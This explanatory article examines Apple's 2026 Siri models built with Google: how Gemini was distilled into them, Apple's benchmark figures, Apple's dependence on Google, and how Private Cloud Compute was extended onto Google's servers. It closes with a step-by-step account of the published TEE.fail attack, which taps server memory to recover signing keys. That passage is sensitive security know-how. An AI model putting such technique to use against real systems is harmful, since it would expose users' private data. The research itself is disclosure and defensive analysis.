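On Apple's quarterly call with financial analysts on January 29, Ben Reitzes asked how Apple had come to choose Google, according to the transcript in *This is Tim* (Snell, 2026). Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, repeated that Google's technology was the most capable foundation and added that Apple would keep running on the device and in PCC with its usual privacy standards. He would not discuss the arrangement with Google further.

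Another analyst, Samik Chatterjee, asked whether working with Google changed how much Apple meant to use its own private cloud. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, declined to discuss the collaboration but said that Apple generally uses a mix of its own and other companies' data center capacity. He was explaining Apple's capital spending, and his answer did not settle whether Siri would stay on Apple's machines.

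When asked whether Apple had reserved enough capacity in case the new Siri proved popular, Cook said the company "either have or are putting capacity in for it", but he didn't say whose capacity it was.

On February 4, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that Google was working with Apple "as their preferred Cloud provider" and to develop the new models. The joint statement had not described Google as Apple's preferred cloud provider. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, used almost the same words as Pichai. Neither explained what Apple would use the cloud for or mentioned Siri users' data in those remarks. When an investor asked about Google's AI partnerships, including the one with Apple, the executives ignored the question, Çıtak (2026) reported.

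Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, used the phrase again at a conference on April 22. As 9to5Mac (2026) quoted him, Google was Apple's preferred cloud provider "to develop" the models. That could be read as training only, whereas Pichai had listed the cloud role and the development work separately. But a preposition in a keynote speech is weak evidence, and the wording could not settle where Siri would run.

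### How the press read it

Many early articles gave the most reassuring interpretation of what the joint statement left out. AppleInsider reported that Google had confirmed it would operate under PCC and Apple's rules, and compared the arrangement to the ChatGPT one, under which OpenAI may not train on users' data. Google had confirmed only that Apple Intelligence would run on PCC. AppleInsider inferred the rest, which was reasonable as long as PCC meant Apple's servers.

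After Cook's call, 9to5Mac ran the headline *Apple confirms Gemini-powered Siri will use Private Cloud Compute*, which was accurate and remained so in June. But in November, 9to5Mac had explained that Google would get no user data because the model would run on Apple's own servers. A reader who remembered that explanation would have thought the January headline ruled out the use of Google's servers.

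Fortune's newsletter came closer to the eventual arrangement. In *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*, Nusca (2026) wrote that Apple would use Google Cloud services as well as Gemini to support Siri. He had no inside information and seems to have taken the words "cloud technology" literally.

### The reports that Google would host Siri

The first detailed report that Google might host a Siri model came on January 21, nine days after the joint statement. Bloomberg's *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (Gurman, 2026) described two Siri projects. The first, planned for iOS 26.4 that spring, would run the model with 1.2 trillion parameters, known inside Apple as Apple Foundation Models version 10, on Apple's PCC servers. The second, a full chatbot code-named Campos and planned for iOS 27, would use a stronger version 11, comparable to Gemini 3, Google's newest generation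 at the time. Apple and Google were discussing whether to run version 11 on Google's servers, using TPUs.

Gurman was right that the strongest model might go to Google. Apple's largest model answers requests on Nvidia chips rather than TPUs, though he had reported only that the companies were discussing TPUs. The rebuilt Siri arrived with iOS 27 instead of in the spring as planned.

Given his report, the 1.2 trillion figure may also be a poor guide to the size of AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Bloomberg gave that figure for version 10, but Apple had planned version 11 for the Siri it eventually released.

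By March 2, the talks had apparently become more concrete. The Information reported that Google had, at Apple's request, looked into setting up servers in its data centers for a Gemini-powered Siri that would meet Apple's privacy standards. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026) relays the reasons:

- The chips in PCC servers came from consumer devices and coped poorly with models as large as Gemini.
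- PCC took longer to update than other servers.
- Apple expected demand to jump once the new Siri came out.

Apple seemed to have servers to spare. On average it was using only about 10 percent of PCC's capacity, and some of the machines were still in warehouses. A surge in demand could have used up that surplus quickly. But because Apple asked to use another company's servers while some of its own were idle, its own were probably the wrong kind. Later reports also suggest this.

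According to the same report, Apple had also been wary of Google's cloud for years, and Federighi repeatedly vetoed using it for AI work on privacy grounds until Google changed its security systems in 2023 to Apple's satisfaction. In June, Apple confirmed the report's central claim that Google would host part of Siri, but the account of idle servers and internal vetoes remains unconfirmed.

A March 25 report in The Information seemed to point in the opposite direction. In *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model*, Lessin, Efrati and Woo (2026) wrote that Apple could use Gemini to train smaller models, a method known as distillation. Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centers, according to 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes*.

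If Apple had Gemini in its own data centers, it probably still needed Google's because Siri requires a faster model than distillation does. A model can take all night to produce training examples, but a Siri user needs an answer in seconds. Apple could therefore have had a copy of Gemini that was good enough for distillation but far too slow for Siri. In its June 8 overview, Apple neither confirmed nor denied that it had distilled Gemini, but it confirmed that most of the new models were made for its own chips.

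In late May, The Information reported that Apple had struggled to get the full Gemini model to work on PCC. 9to5Mac quoted the report as saying the model had "trillions of parameters" and needed too much computing power. Some Siri requests would therefore run on a licensed version of Gemini in Google Cloud. Apple had also approved an Nvidia privacy technology for use there, which suggested that those requests would run on Nvidia chips.

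Apple's June disclosures confirmed the reported location and chips. It is less clear whether the model is, in The Information's words, "a licensed version of Gemini". Apple calls it AFM 3 Cloud Pro and counts it among its own models, and Federighi insisted that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported his remark but still described Apple as relying on Google AI models, though different ones from those Google uses. A version of Gemini made only for Apple would be consistent with both Federighi's statement and The Information's.

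The last of these reports appeared in early June, a few days before Apple's developer conference. The Information now identified the chip as Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and the privacy technology as Nvidia's version of confidential computing. 9to5Mac's *Report details Apple’s plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri* quotes the key passages. MacRumors' *Apple's Overhauled Siri Will Reportedly Run on Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* (2026) adds, from the same report, that a modified Gemini had run too slowly on Apple's servers.

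This was a change from 2024, when Federighi said it was essential for privacy that Apple Intelligence use only Apple servers, according to AppleInsider's *Revamped Siri will tap Nvidia chips for fast private cloud computing*. Nvidia soon confirmed that Apple was using Blackwell chips with confidential computing in Google Cloud. The reported slow trial on Apple's own servers is plausible, given what Apple then did, but Apple has not confirmed it.

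The Information reported in May that Apple would probably keep the PCC name, but in June it called the system's role in the new Siri unclear. On June 8, Apple kept the name and claimed that PCC's guarantees would be the same on Google's machines.

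## What "based on Gemini" turned out to mean, June 2026

At its developer conference on June 8, 2026, Apple described a family of five models that it calls "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Only the most capable one runs in Google's data centers.

| Model | Main tasks | Parameters | Chips | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | General text tasks and image understanding | 3 billion | Apple | The user's device |
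| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Siri's more expressive voices and more accurate dictation | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Apple's more powerful chips | The user's device |
| AFM 3 Cloud | General requests that need a server | Not public | Apple | Apple's servers, in its own data centers or rented space |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Creating and editing images | Not public | Apple | Apple's servers, in its own data centers or rented space |
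| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and agentic tool use | Not public | Nvidia | Google's data centers |

In agentic tool use, a model works through a task in several steps, using apps or other software. For example, it might find Mom's flight, check whether the flight is late, and then message whoever is picking her up.

Apple hasn't disclosed how it divides requests among the models, so outsiders can't tell what share goes to Google. But Apple calls AFM 3 Cloud its "server-side workhorse", which suggests that most server requests stay on Apple's own machines.

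### How Apple trained the models

Apple's account of the training is only two paragraphs long. The models were first pre-trained on the latest generation of Google's TPUs, learning to predict text. They then went through supervised fine-tuning, which uses example requests paired with good answers, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

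Finally, Apple adapted four of the models to its own chips and AFM 3 Cloud Pro to Nvidia's. Part of this work was compressing the models. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding parameters to a few permitted values lets them be stored in much less space but introduces small errors. Apple used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it.

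The models can be heavily compressed. Julien Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied AFM 3 Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro without opening any model files, and found that it stores its 20 billion parameters in a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about two bits per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the file would be 40 gigabytes.

Apple says all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialized, but it hasn't explained what that means. It could mean one partly trained model that engineers reworked into five, or just a common stock of data and methods. Apple could have built the foundation from scratch or started from something Google supplied. The looser meaning, shared data and methods, is plausible because the five models have very different structures, and parameters made for a small language model won't simply load into an image generator.

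Apple's claim to the architectures, or how the models' parts fit together, is better documented. AFM 3 Cloud improves on a design Apple introduced in 2025 for its PCC servers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialized blocks and uses only a few of them for each word. AFM 3 Core Advanced uses a technique called instruction-following pruning to choose which parameters to load from flash storage. Apple's researchers submitted their paper on the technique in January 2025, as MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* points out. That was a year before Apple and Google announced their deal.

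### What Gemini contributed

The press struggled to describe Gemini's role. MacRumors published *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) on June 8 and *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) on June 9. Both headlines are defensible. *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) explains that Google uses the name "Gemini" for its models and often for its assistant too.

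Apple's written overview doesn't mention Gemini. The best evidence comes from a talk its executives gave to reporters after the keynote. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the four models for Apple's chips were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", meaning Google's most advanced ones. Published versions of this sentence differ slightly. Miller's transcript has "outwards" instead of "outputs", an obvious slip, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which MacRumors and MacStories mention.

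Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher generates answers to many prompts, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text.

A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "Mom's flight lands at", and the teacher gives "six" a probability of 70 percent, "seven" 20 percent and "noon" 10 percent. An ordinary training text would contain only the word its author wrote. The student also learns from the teacher's probabilities which other words are reasonable, and how reasonable. Training adjusts the student to reduce a penalty, −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* is the student's. A student that guesses 40, 40 and 20 percent has a penalty of 0.99. If it matches the teacher exactly, the penalty falls to its minimum,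 0.80.

Apple hasn't disclosed which version it used. "Outputs" could also include scores that Gemini gave the student models' answers during reinforcement learning. The richer version would have required more access to Gemini than ordinary customers get, and The Information reported in March that Apple had that access.

Simon found one trace of Google in AFM 3 Core Advanced. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into words and word fragments, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare a teacher's probabilities with a student's, because both models split a sentence in the same places. The match fits well with distillation but doesn't prove it, since Apple could have adopted the vocabulary for other reasons.

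Subramanya's own description shows that Apple distilled Gemini into four of its models to some extent, but how much of their ability came from Gemini is unknown. AppleInsider acknowledged the distillation but still told readers they would "never touch a drop of Google code". That is probably true, but a student model stores what it learns from its teacher model in its parameters, not its code.

At the other extreme, *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, describes all five models as distilled from Gemini. It also quotes Subramanya as saying that they were "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", but those words are MacRumors' interpretation. In the published quotations, Subramanya did not use the word "distillation" or include AFM 3 Cloud Pro among the models that Apple had refined in this way.

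Subramanya said of AFM 3 Cloud Pro only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models" and that Apple had worked with Google and Nvidia to run it. The German report *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* described this model as the one most closely tied to Google. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood from the announcements that Apple was licensing a custom model derived from Gemini, which roughly matched The Information's report in May.

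If Willison's reading is right for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, then either the four smaller models also began with something from Gemini, or Apple was using the phrase "common initial foundation" loosely. Apple has not confirmed it, but AFM 3 Cloud Pro still seems most likely to be a customized Gemini. That would explain both the similar quality and why Subramanya described the other four models separately.

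### The missing technical report

Apple promised a technical report with more detail, including benchmarks, "later this summer", but it does not seem to have appeared. A later copy of Apple's overview adds a link to a paper on Siri's voices but still has the same promise and test results. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not even published a model card (the standard summary of what a model is and how well it performs) for AFM 3 Core Advanced.

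Apple had been much quicker the year before, releasing that generation's technical report on July 17, less than six weeks after the conference, and updating its earlier figures to match (Apple, 2025).

*Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026) explains how a device produces Siri's new voices. AFM 3 Core Advanced generates a series of codes that represent the speech, and a second, smaller system turns them into sound quickly enough for a conversation. The paper is useful on that last step, but it doesn't help establish how much of the language model came from Gemini.

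### How much better the models are

For now, Apple's June figures are the main evidence of what the collaboration achieved. Apple's own graders judged the answers on instruction following, truthfulness and presentation. In some tests, they compared answers from an old and a new model side by side. Apple published the percentage of cases in which graders preferred each model, and in the remaining cases they presumably had no preference.

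| Test | Preferred the new model | Preferred the old system | No preference | New model's share when there was a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, image understanding | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

The text result for AFM 3 Cloud is by far the strongest. Graders preferred its responses more than seven times as often as those of the 2025 server model, and Apple reports a consistent lead across all the language groups it tested. For image understanding, graders had no preference more than half the time. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the new voices 4.15 and the old ones 3.87. For conversational text, the ratings were 4.24 and 3.82.

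Apple gave no side-by-side results for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. It instead reported scores from a test in which graders rate each answer separately. AFM 3 Cloud's overall satisfaction score was about 36 percent higher than the 2025 server model's. AFM 3 Cloud Pro's score was about 10 percent higher than AFM 3 Cloud's for text, and 14 percent higher for both image understanding and math.

These are relative improvements, and Apple did not publish the scores themselves. If the 2025 model had scored 50 out of 100, AFM 3 Cloud would have scored 68 and AFM 3 Cloud Pro about 75. On this measure, AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's servers, achieves most of the improvement since 2025, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's data centers, adds comparatively little. But the measure is an average over many kinds of request. Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and agentic tool use, where a stronger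 model ought to help most, and it published no separate scores for those tasks.

Apple also didn't disclose how many prompts or graders it used, or whether the graders knew which model wrote each answer. It tested versions still in development, so the released models may do better or worse.

The biggest omission is a comparison with other companies' models. Apple's 2025 server model was easy to beat. When Dittmar and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, it did noticeably worse than Apple had reported. Gemini 3 Pro, then at the top of the public ranking they consulted, led it by 16.7 to 22.8 percent, depending on the test. The gap was wider still on a harder version of MMLU. AFM 3 Cloud could therefore be far better than the 2025 model and still be well behind Gemini. Subramanya's remark that AFM 3 Cloud Pro is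 about as good as Google's best models may be right, but Apple published no numbers to support it.

Simon compared AFM 3 Core Advanced with three open models that run on the same Mac. It came last on a set of 20 math problems, but it used about a third of the energy of the best model and far less memory. The test was small, and Apple advises developers not to use its on-device model for basic math. Still, Apple designed this model to fit on a phone, and help from Gemini doesn't remove the limits that come with that.

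### What the executives ruled out

In the same talk, Federighi said that Siri AI doesn't contain the Gemini app or any of its code, and that it uses no part of Google Assistant. He said it also uses none of the models that Google offers its customers, and none of "the infrastructure and means" by which Google delivers them. Google Search, he added, is not the foundation of its knowledge.

He said Apple instead uses a program called the System Orchestrator to coordinate each request. For the question about Mom's flight, it would search the device's index of personal content for the airline's email. It can also use what is on the screen and trigger actions inside apps. It then chooses a model on the device or, for a harder question, one in PCC. Answers about current events and general facts draw on Apple's World Knowledge Service, which the company has been building for years.

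These statements rule out some ways Google might have received the question. No Gemini app code on the phone can send it to Google, and the question doesn't enter the systems where Google handles prompts from its own Gemini users.

They don't rule out Google's computers, though. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google Cloud, a service Google sells to customers. Federighi was talking about how Google delivers its own models, so he didn't contradict this, but a listener could easily have concluded that Siri AI used no Google infrastructure.

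Bloomberg reported his remark about the models together with his promise that requests are "never accessible to anyone". The promise may be true, but it doesn't follow from the remark, because privacy depends on where a model runs and how well that machine protects the data, not on whose model it is.

Distillation requires prompts for the teacher model to answer. If Apple had taken these prompts from Siri's users, Google might have been able to see them, but Apple says it kept users' private data and interactions out of training.

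In October, MacRumors found signs of a setting in Apple TV test software that would let Apple collect users' text and audio interactions with Siri to "help improve foundation models". Users would have to allow this, and Apple might use the data to test models rather than train them. But if Apple did train future models on it, the company would need to explain whether any of the data reached Google.

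### Has Apple handed Google leverage?

Apple may have come to depend on Google commercially, even if Google never sees users' questions. Two days after the announcement, the columnist Parmy Olson warned in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (2026) that Apple risked relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage.

There are good reasons to worry about Apple's dependence on Google. Google supplied the chips for pre-training and the model Apple learned from, and now houses the machines for Siri's hardest tasks. It also competes with the iPhone through Android, and puts Gemini on Android phones. When the contract comes up for renewal, Google could ask for much more money or keep its newest models for itself. If AI chips were scarce, it could be tempted to serve its own products first. There is no evidence that Google has done any of this.

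Apple says the models are its own. It designed them for its own products and mostly for its own chips, and it controls the software that routes each request to a model. AppleInsider went further, calling the result "Apple software all the way down".

Apple's case is convincing for the four models on its own hardware. Olson's is stronger for AFM 3 Cloud Pro and for whatever Apple builds next. A company can own a model outright and still need the teacher model it was trained from to make a better one, especially if competitors keep improving.

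Apple also has leverage over Google, which wants to remain the iPhone's default search engine and so has a lot to lose from a dispute. Apple could also return to Anthropic or OpenAI, which it considered before choosing Google, but it would have less bargaining power if it had to replace Google quickly.

Apple has made it easier for developers to switch between models in their own apps. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, they can use the same programming interface for Apple's models and for others such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. But this doesn't give Siri a substitute for AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

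### What Apple could keep running without Google

Apple and Google have kept their contract private, so outsiders don't know how much notice Google would have to give or whether Apple could keep using models that had learned from Gemini. If it could, the consequences would differ greatly from model to model.

The two on-device models would keep working as before, since they are already on people's phones, tablets and computers and don't need a connection to Google. AFM 3 Cloud and the image model would also keep running for as long as Apple maintained the servers. Apple could probably also keep improving all four to some extent. Simon found that the on-device model works with small add-on files called adapters, and suspects that Apple uses them to tune it for individual features. Making new adapters takes far less computing than training a whole model.

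Without a successor, the models would gradually fall behind and their knowledge would go out of date, though the World Knowledge Service could partly compensate for the outdated knowledge. Apple has introduced a new generation every June since 2024, so the loss would probably affect it within about a year. To train the next generation without Google, Apple would have to adapt its training to other chips and find another teacher model or do without one. The trillion-parameter replacement for Gemini that Bloomberg reported in 2025 might help, but Apple has not confirmed that it exists.

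AFM 3 Cloud Pro would stop working as soon as Google switched off the machines. Apple could send the model's requests to AFM 3 Cloud instead if Apple had enough servers. Based on Apple's scores, average satisfaction would fall by about 9 percent for text and 12 percent for image understanding. The most demanding features might get much worse than that or stop working.

Apple could also move the model elsewhere. Apple optimized it for Nvidia's chips rather than Google's TPUs, so another cloud company with the same hardware could in principle run it, as could Apple if it bought the chips. But if the model is a customized Gemini, Apple might need Google's permission to move it. Apple would also have to repeat much of the security work it did with Google and Nvidia. The first report of talks about using Google's servers came out in January 2026, and Siri AI reached the public in September, so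 a move could easily take most of a year unless Apple had prepared a second host in advance.

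## Extending Private Cloud Compute into Google's data centers, June 2026

AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model for Siri's hardest tasks, runs in Google's data centers on servers that Google, a competitor, owns and operates. Apple doesn't choose the guards or repair technicians. Even so, Apple said in its June 8 announcement that PCC's five requirements "remain exactly the same" there and that only the implementation was new.

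The new implementation had a lot to make up for, because in 2024 Apple met several of those requirements by building and owning everything.

### What ownership used to guarantee

Apple's own servers don't encrypt a question while the model processes it. Apple could accept that because every layer of software on those servers was its own.

A Google server has an additional layer beneath the virtual machines (VMs), called the hypervisor. This host program runs the VMs and can normally read everything inside them. If Apple had moved its 2024 software into an ordinary VM at Google, a Google engineer could have copied the question about Mom's flight from outside the VM, without logging in to Apple's software.

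| What Apple needs | On Apple's own servers | In Google's data centers |
|---|---|---|
| A signature that phones can trust | Apple's security chip signs the attestation | Chips from other companies have to vouch for the machine |
| Administrators who can't read requests | Apple leaves out remote shells and debugging tools | The processor has to shield requests from the host, and the host needs similar restrictions |
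| Hardware without hidden additions | Apple photographs, seals and inspects each server | Apple keeps a ledger of approved machines and relies on Google's controls |
| Custody of the machines | Apple owns them, even in rented space | Google's staff guard, repair and replace them |
| A service that stays on | Apple decides | Google can switch it off |

The phone's side of the system depends much less on who owns the server. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs, so Google can't add its own program to the approved list. The anonymous tokens and the outside relay also work the same way whichever company owns the server.

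### What each company's chips prove

The hardware protection starts before the operating system loads, because a server runs its firmware first and anyone who replaces that firmware controls the machine before any other safeguard has loaded. Google's security chip, Titan, sits between the flash memory that stores the firmware and the components that start from it, including the main processor. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), a server can't join the working fleet unless its startup software carries valid signatures. If somebody rewrites the flash memory, Titan still reports its actual contents. Google can also use Titan to stop an attacker from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws.

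Titan can therefore show that a particular Google machine started with firmware Google authorized. In the design Google described in 2024, however, it reports this to Google's control systems. That helps protect against a rogue technician but not against Google itself, so Apple needed evidence about the host that someone outside Google could check.

At the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco in late June, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, described an environment in which attestation covers both the confidential VM and the host system beneath it, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

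Intel provides Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the technology that makes the VM confidential. Intel's TDX module is software that runs in a protected mode of the processor, between the VM and the hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls when the VM runs and how much memory it has, but only through the module. The hypervisor can also withhold resources from the VM or shut it down, and Intel doesn't try to prevent that.

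TDX also produces a signed report on the processor's configuration and the software in the VM. The report includes version numbers for Intel's own components, which lets a customer refuse a machine that lacks a security fix. Google Cloud offers another report on the VM's boot loader and kernel. However, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* shows that the signature on this report comes from a virtual security chip that Google manages in software, so a customer who wants protection from Google can't rely much on it.

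Google security researchers found serious flaws in TDX when they examined it with Intel's help in mid-2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes one vulnerability that let the host take over a confidential VM completely and four more that leaked secrets from the TDX module. Newer features, such as moving a running VM between machines, had added almost 35,000 lines of code to the module. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities before the report came out in February 2026, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

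The review is reassuring because Google looked for these flaws, reported them and published them. But for a while, people at Google, which TDX is supposed to keep out, knew a way to get past it that the public didn't.

Nvidia's technology protects the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, but it depends on a confidential VM on the main processor. The VM has to hold the question first and then pass it to the GPU over a connection that the host could tap. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how Nvidia protects this connection. As the machine starts, the Nvidia driver inside the VM and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to protect the traffic between them. The GPU also signs an attestation report with a key derived from an identity that Nvidia built into the silicon.

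Gu and colleagues studied the H100, the generation before the Blackwell chips in PCC. The H100 did not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, which matter for a very large model because it has to spread over several GPUs. Blackwell encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), though no cloud company offered the chip in its confidential mode when that paper appeared. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) has since measured a system that pairs Blackwell with TDX. In that system, a remote user checks one report from Intel's side and one from Nvidia's, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestations passes.

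The GPU's report proves that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip in confidential mode. Outsiders know much less about what the chip's firmware does. Nvidia has published some of the drivers, but Gu and colleagues had to work out the rest by intercepting messages between the software and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They reported the security problems they found to Nvidia. Because the VM configures the GPU, an attacker who breaks into the VM also gets past Nvidia's protection.

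NVIDIA promises users that "not even the system's builders" can look at their data. That promise overstates the protection because, according to Gu and colleagues, the technology is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks on the chip.

### What Apple added

Apple decided to check what software the host runs, even though confidential computing should in theory make this unnecessary by keeping the host out of the VM. To spy on the VM from the host, an attacker therefore has to get spying software onto a host that is supposed to run only known software, and then defeat TDX.

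In his talk, Krstić set out a scale for cloud AI systems that explains why Apple took these extra measures. Level 0 relies on policy. Level 1 adds sealed, auditable servers with a measured startup and tamper-resistant logs, and Level 2 adds public transparency, anonymous access and protection against targeting. Level 3 adds resistance to sophisticated side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain, and requires as little trust as possible in the cloud provider. Converge Digest reports that Apple refused to lower its requirements for the move to Google. PCC unsurprisingly does well on Apple's own scale, but the requirements added at Level 3 do describe what a confidential VM lacks by itself.

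Three of Apple's additions concern the machine and the host.

The host software is open source. Apple and Google engineered it together for PCC, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Outsiders can't normally inspect what a cloud company runs underneath its customers' VMs. If the attestation covers the host, researchers can in principle learn which host software is running and read its source code. To confirm that the running software matches that source, they also need reproducible builds, which Apple doesn't provide for its own servers. Neither company promised them in its June announcement.

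Apple also requires two independent roots of trust for any component that could leak user data. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concluded that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the chain of trust. That conclusion is reasonable for those components, but in June Apple didn't list them or say which two vendors vouch for each.

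The third addition is an append-only ledger of every Google machine in PCC. It fills a gap in attestation, which shows what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. A genuine Intel processor on an attacker's premises can still produce a genuine Intel report. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the general remedy. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation or in the vendor's certificate, and the checker compares this identifier with a list of machines that a trusted organization manages.

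Google already runs a registry of this sort for its cloud customers. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows them how to extract the identifier from a TDX report and look it up. The registry returns the machine's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. But a customer who uses it has to trust Google's records. Apple keeps its own ledger for PCC, so Google can't secretly add a machine to it.

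A ledger is only as reliable as the checks made before each machine is added. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which requires demanding checks, such as having members witness the machine in person, and a majority vote for each addition. Apple's June statement didn't explain how a Google machine gets onto its ledger. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the outside audit of how the company prepares PCC servers, covers a period that ended in April, before Apple announced that any of them were Google's.

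Apple's other three additions limit what an attacker gains from a bug in the software that handles requests. Apple uses similar patterns on its own servers.

- A dedicated process does the first reading of each incoming request, in its own namespace, a Linux feature that restricts which parts of the system a program can see. A malformed request that exploits a bug there shouldn't reach anyone else's question.
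- The inference software restarts often. Many users have to share it, because loading a huge model separately for every question would take far too long. Frequent restarts limit how long leftover data or an intruder can remain. Apple didn't give the interval.
- A separate confidential VM, cut off from outside input, holds the keys that the attestation vouches for. An intruder in the inference software could read the questions passing through it at the time. With the keys, the same person could also decrypt requests intercepted elsewhere, perhaps long after losing access to the machine.

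Apple said that the Google Cloud version would gradually reach "the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. The first people to test Siri AI therefore used it without some of these protections, and Apple did not specify which were missing.

### Six ways to reach the question

Suppose a user asks Siri to find Mom's flight, check whether it is late and tell the family when to leave, and Siri sends the request to AFM 3 Cloud Pro. The table shows how six attackers or failures could expose the request.

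| Attack | Main protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A curious Google administrator looks at the VM from the host | TDX and Nvidia encrypt the data outside the chips, and PCC's rules forbid privileged access to the host | Traffic volumes and timing. The administrator can also turn the machine off |
| Someone tampers with the host system | Titan checks the startup firmware, attestation exposes changed host software, and TDX still shields the VM | A bug in approved host software that an attacker exploits after startup |
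| Someone adds or alters a machine | The hardware ledger excludes unlisted machines, and a second vendor has to vouch for sensitive parts | A machine that someone altered before Apple listed it, or later without replacing its chips |
| A vendor's signing key leaks | A second root of trust, from another vendor | Components with only one root, or two signatures that don't verifiably come from the same machine |
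| Someone with physical access taps the memory | Memory encryption, Google's site security and the ledger | Secrets in a listed machine, if an insider can reach it |
| Apple approves bad software | The permanent log entry, published software and rewards for finding flaws | Every request that the software handles before somebody notices |

InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what happens when a government makes a legal demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. If the encryption holds, Google can hand over encrypted memory and some traffic records, but not users' questions. A government that could also compel Google to tamper with a machine would have the same options as an insider with physical access. Apple and Google haven't disclosed which of Google's regions host PCC, so outsiders can't tell which governments could try this.

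A host's fingerprint covers only the software it loaded, so the phone can't detect an attacker who exploits a bug in that software after it loads. The attacker would still need a flaw in TDX, or a side channel, to get from the host into the VM. The 2025 review found such a flaw, so the combination is unlikely but plausible.

An attacker with the key from a single Intel processor can sign false reports, but Sakurai points out that Intel's certificate ties this key to the processor's identifier. If the processor isn't in Apple's ledger, the forgery should be rejected. A leak of Intel's own certificate-signing key would be much worse, because the attacker could then forge a certificate for a processor that *is* in the ledger, and only the other vendor's signature could expose the fraud.

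Google's, Intel's and Nvidia's chips offer no protection in only one case, when Apple approves bad software. The risk is real. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a flaw in PCC's code that earned its finder $150,000. The risk existed before the move to Google, but the Google version adds other companies' code, which could also contain mistakes.

### Tapping the memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security firm disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of recent Intel and AMD servers. Earlier work had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand electronics, tweezers and a soldering iron (Chuang, Seto et al., *TEE.fail*, 2026).

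Their device, an interposer, fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker watch data travel to and from the processor. All of this data is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so if the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the scrambled value is the same both times. The attacker can therefore learn to recognize a scrambled value without being able to decrypt it.

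This is enough to steal a signing key. The processor makes each signature using a secret number, which it handles in small pieces. Suppose each piece is 4 bits long, with 16 possible values. The signing code first fills a table with one entry for each value, and the attacker records the scrambled form of every entry. The code then looks up one entry for each piece. If the attacker sees the scrambled form of entry 9, the piece is 9. A 256-bit number has 64 such pieces, so 64 lookups reveal all of it. The attacker can then calculate the permanent key from that number and the finished signature. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

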